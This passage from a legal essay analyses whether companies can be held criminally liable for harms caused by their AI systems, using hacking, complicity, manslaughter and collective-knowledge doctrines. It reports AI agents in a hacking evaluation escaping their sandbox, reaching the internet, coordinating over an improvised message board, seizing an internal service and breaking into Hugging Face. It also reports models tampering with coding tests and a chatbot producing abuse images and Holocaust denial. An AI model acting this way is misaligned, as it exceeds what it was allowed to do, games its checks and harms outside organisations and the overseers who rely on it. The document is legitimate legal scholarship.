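Gervais and Nay do not think such evidence makes a machine criminally guilty. In their view, a system's conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim for damages but not in a criminal trial, and criminal law should remain a backstop. For crimes, they look to the people who deploy a system, who may be reckless if they know it behaves unpredictably and release it into a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards. They also suggest that courts might lower the evidentiary threshold when a system's behaviour is hard to explain. That would be difficult to defend in a prosecution,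 because the state must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt and a defendant's inability to explain a model is weak evidence of what the defendant intended.

Mukherjee and Chang use the system's characteristics as evidence about the people who made it. They would look for intent in the goals built into the system, including the reward function that scores its answers in training. They would assess foresight by what the system could predict and whether it flagged the harm in its logs, and the standard of care by its safeguards. A reward function written to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A goal such as maximising engagement whatever the consequences might show recklessness or negligence.

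The first of these proxies is least reliable for reward hacking. If a model learns to tamper with its coding tests, the reward function explains how that happened but does not show that the developer wanted it. If the developer discovered that cheating earned full marks and left the scoring unchanged, the developer's intent would look different, but the important evidence would then be the discovery rather than the reward function.

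The proxy for foresight has more evidence to support it. The chains of thought of OpenAI's models had explicitly mentioned cheating. Mukherjee and Chang would attribute to a developer "constructive knowledge" of dangers that its own system had flagged, meaning that the developer ought to have known of them. Constructive knowledge can support a finding of negligence, but it is not enough for an offence that requires actual knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang present five case studies, which concern tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust claims, and none is a criminal prosecution. They also accept that nobody is at fault when a harm was truly unforeseeable and no flaw in the safeguards enabled it.

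### Punishing the AI itself

Some scholars would convict the machine itself rather than search for a guilty human. The best-known advocate, Gabriel Hallevy, argues that any entity that meets all the requirements of an offence can be guilty of it. Abbott and Sarch seriously consider the idea for what they call Hard AI Crime, in which no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. Punishing the machine might deter developers, who would lose a valuable system if a court ordered it destroyed, and might give victims some public recognition of the wrong.

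One objection is that an AI system has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider three answers. First, the law could attribute a developer's state of mind to the system, but in hard cases no developer has a guilty mind. Second, it could create strict liability offences for AI, but even these normally require a voluntary act, and it is unclear whether software can perform one. Third, it could define mental states by behaviour. A system would have the purpose of causing a result if it monitored its surroundings for ways to make the result more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly.

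By that last definition, the July agents probably broke into Hugging Face on purpose, as a means of getting the answers. If a court combined this definition with Diamantis's proposal, it could attribute both the act and the purpose to OpenAI, which would complete every step of respondeat superior. The company could then be guilty of an intentional crime that no human at the company intended, foresaw or carelessly allowed. For the people who run it, this would amount to strict liability for a serious offence. None of these scholars defends that combination. Abbott and Sarch offer their definition only as a sketch, and Gervais and Nay reject attributing criminal intent to an AI system.

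Abbott and Sarch decide against punishing AI because it would require some form of legal personhood, which might encourage people to treat machines as their equals and lead to further rights over time. Weigend adds that a company can compensate victims and its managers can respond to the threat of punishment, while today's robots can do neither. Abbott and Sarch prefer wider civil liability and perhaps a designated "Responsible Person" for each system, who would commit an offence by negligently failing to supervise it. This person could be a company, and for a commercial product would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. A stronger version would impose strict liability, preferably with fines rather than prison.

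### How prosecutors soften the rule

Respondeat superior is so broad that one disobedient employee can make a large company guilty. Federal prosecutors soften it by choosing which companies to charge. Under the Justice Department's manual, they should consider, among other things, how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company cooperated, and the quality of its system for preventing and detecting crimes, known as a compliance programme, both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. A good programme is not a defence in court, as Hilton's case showed, but it can persuade prosecutors to decline a case or offer a settlement, and it can reduce the fine after a conviction. In England, by contrast, reasonable prevention procedures are a full defence to the separate offence of failing to prevent fraud.

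The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells prosecutors to consider whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. In September 2024 the department added questions about how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, what human decision-making it uses as a baseline for judging an AI system, and how it monitors whether the system works as intended. Another question covers how the company limits "negative or unintended consequences", a phrase broad enough to include behaviour a system learned in training.

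Prosecutors use the guidance to decide what to do about a crime they think they can prove. It does not create an offence or supply a missing mental element. It also gives companies a reason to look for dangerous behaviour and record what they find. A risk assessment that discusses reward hacking, for example, may persuade a prosecutor that the company took the problem seriously. But if managers read it and then restarted a dangerous test without addressing the risk, the same document could help prove that they were reckless.

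## What existing offences require the company to intend or know

Each offence has its own mental element, so evidence that a company's managers were reckless can support one criminal charge but not another. Recent incidents have raised two kinds of offence in particular, breaking into computers and helping someone else commit a crime, both of which usually require intention.

### The federal hacking statute

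The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. Its current text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, includes four offences that might cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. They apply to "protected computers", which include almost any machine on the internet. A company can commit them because the Act defines "person" to include a corporation.

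| Offence | Conduct | Mental state for access | Mental state for damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intention | Damage not required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Access not required, but the sender must act knowingly | Intention | 1 year, or 10 if the harm is serious (more for injury or death) |
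| (a)(5)(B) | Causing damage through unauthorised access | Intention | Recklessness | 1 year, or 5 if the harm is serious |
| (a)(5)(C) | Causing damage and loss through unauthorised access | Intention | None | 1 year |

Serious harm includes losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. An (a)(2) offence is aggravated if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

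Every offence in the table requires someone to intend either the access or the damage. Recklessness appears only in (a)(5)(B), where it applies only to the damage.

The offence in (a)(2)(C) best matches what OpenAI's agents did, because they collected passwords and downloaded private code. Damage is harder to establish, because the Act defines it as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information, and copying a file leaves the original intact. Running unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's machines is more likely to count as damage. Hugging Face's costs in investigating the attack would count as "loss", which the Act defines separately.

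### Switching off the safeguards

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that switching off the safety filters could make OpenAI liable under (a)(5)(B). A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by running a highly capable model on hacking tasks without its usual safeguards and with a restricted route to the internet.

That might well be reckless, but it does not satisfy (a)(5)(B). Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, jurors must find that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly impaired data or a system. If they thought OpenAI had been only reckless about the break-in, they would have to acquit, even if they thought it had also been reckless about the damage.

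In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked, and says that such an owner is responsible for what the tiger does. The comparison works for recklessness, but under (a)(5)(B) the prosecutor would also have to show that the developers intended the system to access a computer without authorization.

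A prosecutor could look for the missing intention in the decision to start the test, but OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, which OpenAI was entitled to do. The case would be much stronger if an employee had seen an agent inside Hugging Face's systems and left it running. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any employee who did. In late May, an internal team did see agents using the internet against the rules, but seeing this is different from intending the agents to enter a particular company's servers.

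Anthropic's incidents would be even harder to prosecute on this theory. Cohen and colleagues recount that, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access. If that is right, nobody at Anthropic had even decided to expose outside systems to the risk.

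Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia held that a car owner had adequately alleged intent under the Act after a remote software update caused unintended damage. This was a civil case at an early stage, and Porsche had meant to send the update. The Act also bars civil suits for negligent software design, which suggests that Congress did not intend it as a general remedy for dangerous programs.

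### What Robert Morris intended

The best-known prosecution over a program that escaped its author's control is that of Robert Tappan Morris. In 1988, as a first-year graduate student at Cornell, he wrote a "worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how poor network security was. It entered machines through bugs in two common programs, through trusted connections between computers and by guessing passwords.

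Morris did not want the worm to crash anything. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he designed it to check whether each computer already had a copy and to stay away if it did. He worried that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Machines across the country crashed, and a message explaining how to kill the worm arrived too late because the network was clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

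After a jury convicted him, Morris argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove that he intended to stop people using their computers and to cause loss. The Second Circuit disagreed because the 1986 version of the offence put "intentionally" only before the access, whereas the 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm. Of the present offences, (a)(5)(C) is closest to the one Morris committed.

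Morris wrote the code that guessed passwords on machines where he had no account, so he specified the break-ins and was mistaken only about how many copies of the worm there would be. Cohen and colleagues treat the case as a precedent for AI because the worm spread without further direction from him, but he had already programmed it to break in. *Morris* would be a useful precedent if OpenAI had sent its agents to take one file from Hugging Face and they had unexpectedly brought down the site, but on OpenAI's account the break-in itself was unexpected.

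The opinion also contains an argument for the defence. It quotes a Senate committee's explanation that Congress changed the mental state required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A company that carelessly lets an agent out seems closer to that conduct than to what Morris did.

### Whether prosecutors would try

At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the intrusion. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). He is probably right, but the substitution adds a person at OpenAI who intended to gain access, which is the element a prosecutor lacks.

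Former Justice Department officials disagree about the prospects of prosecution. Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit there, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the present Act. In Tucker's report, Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, says the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, another former official, replies that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute" to its developer. The text of the hacking statute supports Bailey and Raj, though Zweiback might have other laws in mind.

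Repeated incidents could change the position. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it did not know they could do that. His argument is persuasive about whether later companies know what agents can do. But under the department's policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. A manager can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that today's run is entering a stranger's computer. Kajunju's argument would come closer to proving intention if the manager knew that the next run was practically certain to end in a break-in.

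Section 4 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the hacking statute and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. It targets people who use AI to break into or damage computers, including those who send AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later criminal purpose. Cohen and colleagues think the order and the summer's incidents together may have created criminal exposure that companies did not have a few months earlier. The order may well make an investigation more likely, but an executive order cannot remove an element from a statute. Section 4 also describes somebody using AI to commit a crime, so it does not address AI behaviour that the company did not want.

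FBI director Kash Patel seems to read the priority narrowly. Asked in Congress about the autonomous attacks in September, he said the bureau needed to pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". As of Tucker's report on 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation.

### The British version

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* leads to much the same result. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone who sends out an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty. The offence does not cover someone who starts what they believe to be a sealed test.

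Section 3, which covers impairing a computer's operation, requires only recklessness about the impairment. Section 3ZA requires only recklessness about serious damage to, for example, human welfare or the economy, and allows a life sentence in the worst cases. Both sections also require the defendant to do or cause an unauthorised act while knowing that it is unauthorised. Under (a)(5)(B), too, recklessness about the damage is not enough by itself.

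*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the July intrusion appears to lack the intention that section 1 requires. It identifies a possible gap in the law for people who recklessly or negligently release a system capable of serious cyber harm.

Section 3A fills a little of that gap by making it an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit one of the other offences. A developer who sold a model while believing that criminals would probably use it for hacking could be guilty without wanting them to succeed. This is one of the few hacking offences for which knowledge of a tendency might be enough. It would not have applied to OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, and an agent that breaks in on its own initiative is not a person who can commit the underlying offence.

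### Florida's investigation of ChatGPT

The second kind of offence, complicity, is at issue in Florida. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and attempted murder. A year later, after reviewing Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, the state opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, said that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder". The legal basis is section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes. If someone commits or attempts a crime, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" it is a principal and is as guilty as that person.

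The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists the records the state subpoenaed:

- OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with and reporting crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026;
- organisation charts naming executives and managers, and lists of the employees who worked on ChatGPT, for three dates up to the day of the shooting;
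- the company's public statements and media about the shooting.

These requests focus on written rules and the people responsible for them. The list does not mention evaluation results, reward functions or internal measurements of how often ChatGPT helped users who were planning violence. If the model's answers came from training rather than a policy, the most useful evidence might be in records the state did not request in April.

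OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She also said the company had proactively given information to the police and was cooperating with the investigation (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*).

The criminal investigation was still under way on 8 September (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Uthmeier's civil case has moved faster. He sued OpenAI on 1 June, and in late September he asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026)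 still described criminal charges as possible at that point.

### What it takes to aid a crime

A person who helps a criminal by accident is not complicit in the crime. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and to have said or done something that was meant to help or encourage the crime and did so. Federal cases do not bind Florida's courts on this point, but three U.S. Supreme Court decisions explain the idea in more detail.

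In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana sale that went wrong, and somebody on his side fired a gun. The government charged him with using a gun in a drug crime or helping someone else to do so. The Court said that an accomplice must take some step to further the crime and must intend to help bring it about. For that offence, the accomplice's intention had to cover the gun as well as the drug sale, so he had to know about the gun early enough to walk away. An accomplice who actively joins the crime with full knowledge of what it involves has the necessary intention, even if he would have preferred that there be no gun.

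The Court gave the example of a shop owner who sells a gun to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use it, and expressed no view on whether the owner is an accomplice. That open question matters a good deal for AI companies.

In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. They said the companies knew that the group used their services and that their algorithms recommended its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the companies did not consciously and culpably take part in this attack merely by knowing in general that terrorists were among their billions of users and failing to remove them.

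In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), another civil case, Mexico alleged that American gun makers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they wanted the illegal sales to happen and acted to make them succeed. It was not enough that the companies carried on their ordinary business and were indifferent to what some dealers did.

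Both civil decisions drew on criminal-law principles. In both, the plaintiffs lost before trial, at a stage when the court assumes the facts they allege are true. A prosecutor would eventually have to prove such facts beyond reasonable doubt.

It is easier to say that OpenAI's product gave the gunman some help than to say the same of Twitter's, because ChatGPT composes its answers while Twitter carried other people's messages. The mental element is no easier to prove, because someone at OpenAI would still have had to know what Ikner was planning and intend to help him. A company that knows some of its users are violent is in much the same position as a gun maker that knows some of its guns reach traffickers.

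Uthmeier's remark about ChatGPT has the same weakness as Ohm's substitution. He imagines a person in the model's place, but the company may have no such person. Even the imagined assistant would not necessarily be guilty of murder, because someone who answered factual questions without realising what they were for would not have intended anyone's death.

### When homicide by carelessness fits better

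A manslaughter charge would not require proof that anyone wanted the victims dead. Florida's manslaughter statute covers killing by "culpable negligence". The state's jury instructions describe this as a course of conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Other states have separate offences of reckless and negligent homicide. For such charges, the company's knowledge of a model's harmful tendency could matter even if nobody there had heard of the killer.

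The subpoenas also make more sense on this theory. Policies on violent threats are poor evidence that OpenAI wanted a shooting, but they could show that managers recognised the danger and how they responded. But the requests also cover the year after the attack, and a policy that OpenAI improved in 2026 would be weak evidence of what its managers understood in 2025.

Michigan prosecutors have charged people with manslaughter over a shooting that someone else carried out. In 2024, separate juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his school. The parents had given him access to a pistol. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed them a violent drawing he had made, and they did not take him home.

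The Crumbleys knew a great deal about one boy, whereas an AI company may know only that a small share of its many users are dangerous. That makes it harder to show that any particular decision was likely to result in a death. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the company's conduct caused the death, even though the gunman himself chose to kill. If the company is accused of failing to warn the police, the prosecutor would need to identify a legal duty to warn them.

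These difficulties would be smaller if an employee had read the conversations, recognised a plan and done nothing, or if tests had shown that the model regularly helped people who said they were going to kill someone. Homicide offences require a death, so they would not cover an intrusion like the one in July.

### The Grok investigation in France

French prosecutors are investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, and Grok, the chatbot built by his company xAI. The inquiry began with alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data. By the time police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, it also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and sexualised images of women and children that Grok had produced, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

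Musk did not appear when the prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on 7 May the prosecutors announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. They asked the judges to place five parties under formal investigation: X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings, Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. If the parties ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. Formal investigation can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. Musk had called the original inquiry "politically motivated".

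Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reports that in a book due out on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. At the end of August the prosecutors were apparently still waiting for that step.

The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. French law defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence, and knowledge is easier to prove than a desire for the offence to succeed. If managers kept an image generator running after learning from complaints what users were making with it, a French court might find the necessary knowledge more readily than an American one. Under the French penal code, a company is liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf.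 The fact that Grok produced the images would therefore not be enough to make the companies guilty, and the judges will still need to find out what particular people knew.

The allegation of Holocaust denial raises the question of trained behaviour more directly. Users who wanted sexual images had a criminal purpose of their own, and the company may have helped them. If Grok denied the Holocaust without being asked to, no user intended the denial, and prosecutors would have to look for intent among the people who built, instructed or supervised the model.

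### Training choices as proof of intent

The programmer and blogger mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, argues that prosecutors should look for a developer's intention in the design. A company chooses what text its model learns from, which answers to reward, what tools and internet access to provide, and what limits to set. Chatbots sound friendly because trainers rewarded friendly answers, and people accept that this was deliberate. The companies whose models broke into other systems had advertised the models' security skills, which include finding ways to break in. On this view, a company that advertised the skill cannot claim to be surprised when its model uses it.

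Few developers could claim to know nothing about the effects of their own training. OpenAI deliberately trained for some of the traits behind the intrusion, such as persistence, and chose to switch off the filters. So many deliberate decisions contributed to the intrusion that "the model did it" is a poor description of what happened.

The decisions show an intention to create the ability, but the offence requires an intention to use it without permission. A locksmith's school intends its students to open locks. If one of them burgles a house, the course explains how he got in but is not evidence that the school wanted the burglary. A reward does not prove approval either, since OpenAI reports that it learned only after the intrusion that its graders had rewarded some of the cheating.

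mortoray also argues that intention carries over when someone tries to hack one system and ends up in another. That is often true, and Britain's section 1 makes the point expressly. But there must be a criminal intention to carry over. OpenAI meant its agents to attack practice targets that it had permission to attack. Someone who shoots at one person and hits another can be guilty of murder, but someone who shoots at a paper target and hits a passer-by did not intend to shoot anyone, though he may have been reckless.

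The law sometimes treats a foreseen result as an intended one. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a murder jury may find intention if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's actions and the defendant knew it. A developer who knew that a reward would almost certainly produce a model that hacked strangers might be treated the same as one who asked for such a model. Foreseeability is a much lower standard, used in negligence.

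The argument is strongest when the training material describes the crime. If a developer collected records of attacks on real companies and rewarded a model for repeating them against new victims, the data and the scoring would be excellent evidence of purpose. With a general-purpose model, the training records are more likely to show what staff noticed and when. mortoray wants companies to give a detailed account of how they built their models, since secrecy lets them present intended behaviour as an accident. A prosecutor would also have good reason to want that account, particularly any message showing that someone noticed the model was earning rewards by breaking into systems and decided to carry on.

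## Collective knowledge, or adding up what employees know

A prosecutor may never find a message showing that one person recognised the danger and decided to carry on. In a large company, one team may notice a warning sign while another team, unaware of it, decides what to do next. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this the problem of "many hands". Respondeat superior does not solve it, because that rule requires a single employee with the whole guilty state of mind. Some American courts have therefore adopted a doctrine of collective knowledge, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know.

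Suppose two people share a flat and a dog. One knows that the dog bites strangers. The other, who has just moved in, knows only that the dog is loose on the stairs. Neither knows that a dangerous dog is loose, but if the household were a company, a court that accepted the collective knowledge doctrine could treat the company as knowing both facts.

### The customer with several cheques

The leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England*, concerns a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. Judge Bownes (1987) wrote the opinion for the First Circuit, the federal appeal court in Boston. Treasury regulations required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than that on 31 visits to the bank's Prudential branch. Each time, he split the amount across two to four cheques and gave them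 all to one teller, who handed him the total in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

Several employees knew a good deal about the withdrawals:

- The two head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, knew how McDonough took out his money and knew that the bank had to file reports. A bank auditor had discussed multiple transactions with them.
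- Simona Wong, a teller, knew that the withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her. She testified that Murphy once deliberately decided not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".
- Jayne Brady, a project coordinator, had sent branch managers and head tellers a memo in May 1983 about reporting multiple transactions that came to more than $10,000 in a day.
- Other employees thought the withdrawals odd, guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was trying to avoid the reports.

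The offence required the bank to have acted willfully, meaning it knew about the reporting duty and specifically intended to break the law. The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find knowledge and two ways to find intent.

| What the jury had to find | Through one employee | Through the bank as an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the duty | An employee knew that a report was due even if the customer used several cheques | Several employees each knew part of the requirement, and the parts added up to the whole |
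| Willfulness | An employee willfully failed to file | The bank was flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties |

The jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and both head tellers. The court fined the bank $1.24 million. The maximum was $500,000 per felony, or $15.5 million in all. The bank also paid the Treasury a civil penalty of $31,000, according to Zagaris (1988), in *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act*.

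### What the court decided

The First Circuit upheld the convictions. It called the collective knowledge instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide their work into compartments and could otherwise claim not to know facts that their employees collectively knew.

The instruction let jurors add up what employees knew, but not combine innocent states of mind into a guilty one. To find willfulness, jurors still needed evidence of either a willful employee or flagrant indifference by the bank. The government had evidence of both. Murphy had chosen not to file, and her colleagues had suspected McDonough without asking whether his withdrawals were reportable. On 7 August 1984, investigators told the branch that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank then missed the deadline for reporting the 31 July withdrawal, which was still eight days away.

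The conviction would therefore probably have survived without the collective knowledge instruction. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the court seems to have relied on the head teller's own willfulness. They work for Covington & Burling, a law firm that defends companies, but the opinion largely supports them. However, the jury acquitted Murphy. It may have convicted the bank for flagrant indifference instead, and the verdict does not show which ground it relied on.

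Lawyers often cite the case as a purer example of collective knowledge than it was. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, writes that separate tellers cashed the cheques and that another employee knew the reporting rule but not the transactions. But according to the court's opinion, a single teller took all the cheques on each visit, and the head tellers knew about both the transactions and the duty to report them. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes a narrower reading by Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who argued in 1997 that the tellers' possible awareness of a crime made the case one of willful blindness. On that reading, a court should add up employees' knowledge only if the company was already avoiding the truth.

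### Why intentions are harder to add

Facts known to different employees can be combined. If one employee knows the amount of a withdrawal and another knows the legal threshold for reporting, a supervisor who spoke to both would know that the bank had to report it. But if neither employee intends to break the law, combining what they know does not create that intention. Recklessness raises a similar difficulty, because it requires someone to be conscious of a risk and disregard it.

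Judges have mostly accepted this distinction. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest while it advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. A jury awarded the government $6.49 million under the False Claims Act, according to Gibson Dunn (2011), the law firm that represented the contractor. The appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had given the jury a collective knowledge instruction. In a passage that Nyquist and colleagues quote, the court objected to proving guilt from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by officials who might never have spoken to one another. Although this was a civil case and the Act defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, that definition did not cover a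 sum of innocent facts.

The Fifth Circuit took a similar view of securities fraud in *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), in which shareholders claimed that INSpire, which supplied software and services to insurers, had misled them. The court considered the state of mind of the officials who made or approved each statement, or supplied information for it, and refused to add up what all the company's employees knew. Under this rule, a press release about a model's safety would not become fraudulent merely because an engineer in another department had seen a bad test result.

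The *Life Care Centers* case, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 2010, is closer to the problem of an AI system that hurts someone. A nursing home resident died after she went down the front stairs in her wheelchair. Justice Cowin explains that she was not wearing a prescribed bracelet that would have set off an alarm and locked the doors. The state charged the company with involuntary manslaughter and planned to prove this by combining several employees' acts and knowledge, even if none was individually guilty. The court unanimously rejected this approach, holding that a company could not be reckless unless at least one of its employees was.

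Ben Robbins of the New England Legal Foundation told WBUR (2010), in *Mass. High Court*, that the state's theory would have punished companies "where nobody has committed a crime". His objection has some force, since ten employees can each make a small mistake without any of them consciously risking a death. But rejecting the theory means a company can escape a manslaughter charge even when its employees' mistakes combine to make it dangerous.

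Massachusetts courts have since allowed prosecutors to pool employees' knowledge but not their intention or recklessness. In a labour-trafficking case against a cleaning company, Judge Blake of the state's Appeals Court called collective knowledge one of two routes to corporate guilt. The court found enough evidence of knowledge to let the charge proceed, according to Nyquist and colleagues.

Federal prosecutors may now be less willing to rely on collective knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues report that in December 2025 two senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual. One of them, Matthew Galeotti, did not want companies held liable for "diffuse knowledge", though he allowed for exceptions. This policy does not bind the states, and a later administration could reverse it.

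### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal prosecutors charged the company, but no individual, with knowingly and willfully breaking pipeline safety rules and with obstructing the investigation. The safety charges concerned matters such as keeping records and assessing risky pipes, so the government did not have to prove that anyone foresaw the explosion.

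A prosecutor told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could charge PG&E on the basis of "the actions of all of its employees". PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees. The judge refused in December 2015. As Nyquist and colleagues explain, he thought employees who knew about a legal duty and disregarded it could together show that the company had violated it willfully. He stressed that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent facts. He also applied a test that was lenient toward the prosecutor, since a court will dismiss an indictment for a mistake before the grand jury only if the mistake prejudiced the defendant.

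At trial the judge was stricter, telling the jury in July 2016 that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. In August the jury convicted the company on six of 12 counts, five for safety violations and one for obstruction. Prosecutors had sought a fine of up to $562 million but dropped the request while the jury was deliberating. In January 2017 the judge imposed the maximum that remained, $3 million, with five years' probation. The judge's final instruction makes it hard to accept at least one commentator's description of the case as a conviction for collective intent.

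The 2015 ruling relied on older cases about trucking companies that ignored rules on drivers' hours, logs and fitness. Nyquist and colleagues point out that in those cases the company had a specific legal duty, the courts read "willfully" to include plain indifference to it, and the facts suggested more than an innocent mistake. The Bank of New England also had such a duty. A similar duty is harder to find for a company testing AI agents, since even California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

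### What OpenAI's employees knew between them

By 7 July 2026, when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, different people at the company had learned different things. On OpenAI's own account, the separate facts included these:

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorized internet access.

B. On-call responders had found the message board on 27 June and traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test.

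Responders discovered on 5 July that someone or something had taken over a shared internal service, and they revoked the agents' credentials.

D. The staff running the test knew that the agents were attempting hacking tasks without the usual safety filters.

E. Whoever approved the restart knew that the evaluations were about to resume.

If a court added together what employees knew, OpenAI would have known on 7 July that it was restarting a hacking test whose agents had been communicating through an improvised channel. It would also have known that agents had reached the internet before and that an internal service had recently come under someone else's control. OpenAI has not identified any one person who knew all of this.

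The employees' combined knowledge comes close to knowledge of a tendency, because it shows that agents in OpenAI's research systems sometimes ignored their limits. It does not amount to knowledge of the break-in, because no employee knew of an attack on Hugging Face, and adding facts together cannot supply one that nobody had. The facts do show a risk to outsiders in general, but someone at OpenAI would have had to draw a further conclusion to get from "agents may have taken over our service" to "agents will take over a stranger's".

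A fair total of what employees knew must also include knowledge that helps the defence. If the company knew everything its employees knew, it also knew about the responders' repairs.

Pooling employees' knowledge would therefore not establish the intention that the federal hacking statute requires, and it would not easily prove recklessness if other courts follow Massachusetts. It would help most with an offence that required only knowledge of the agents' past behaviour. Even then, a prosecutor might not need pooling if the person who approved the restart had heard about A, B and C.

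### Logs that nobody read

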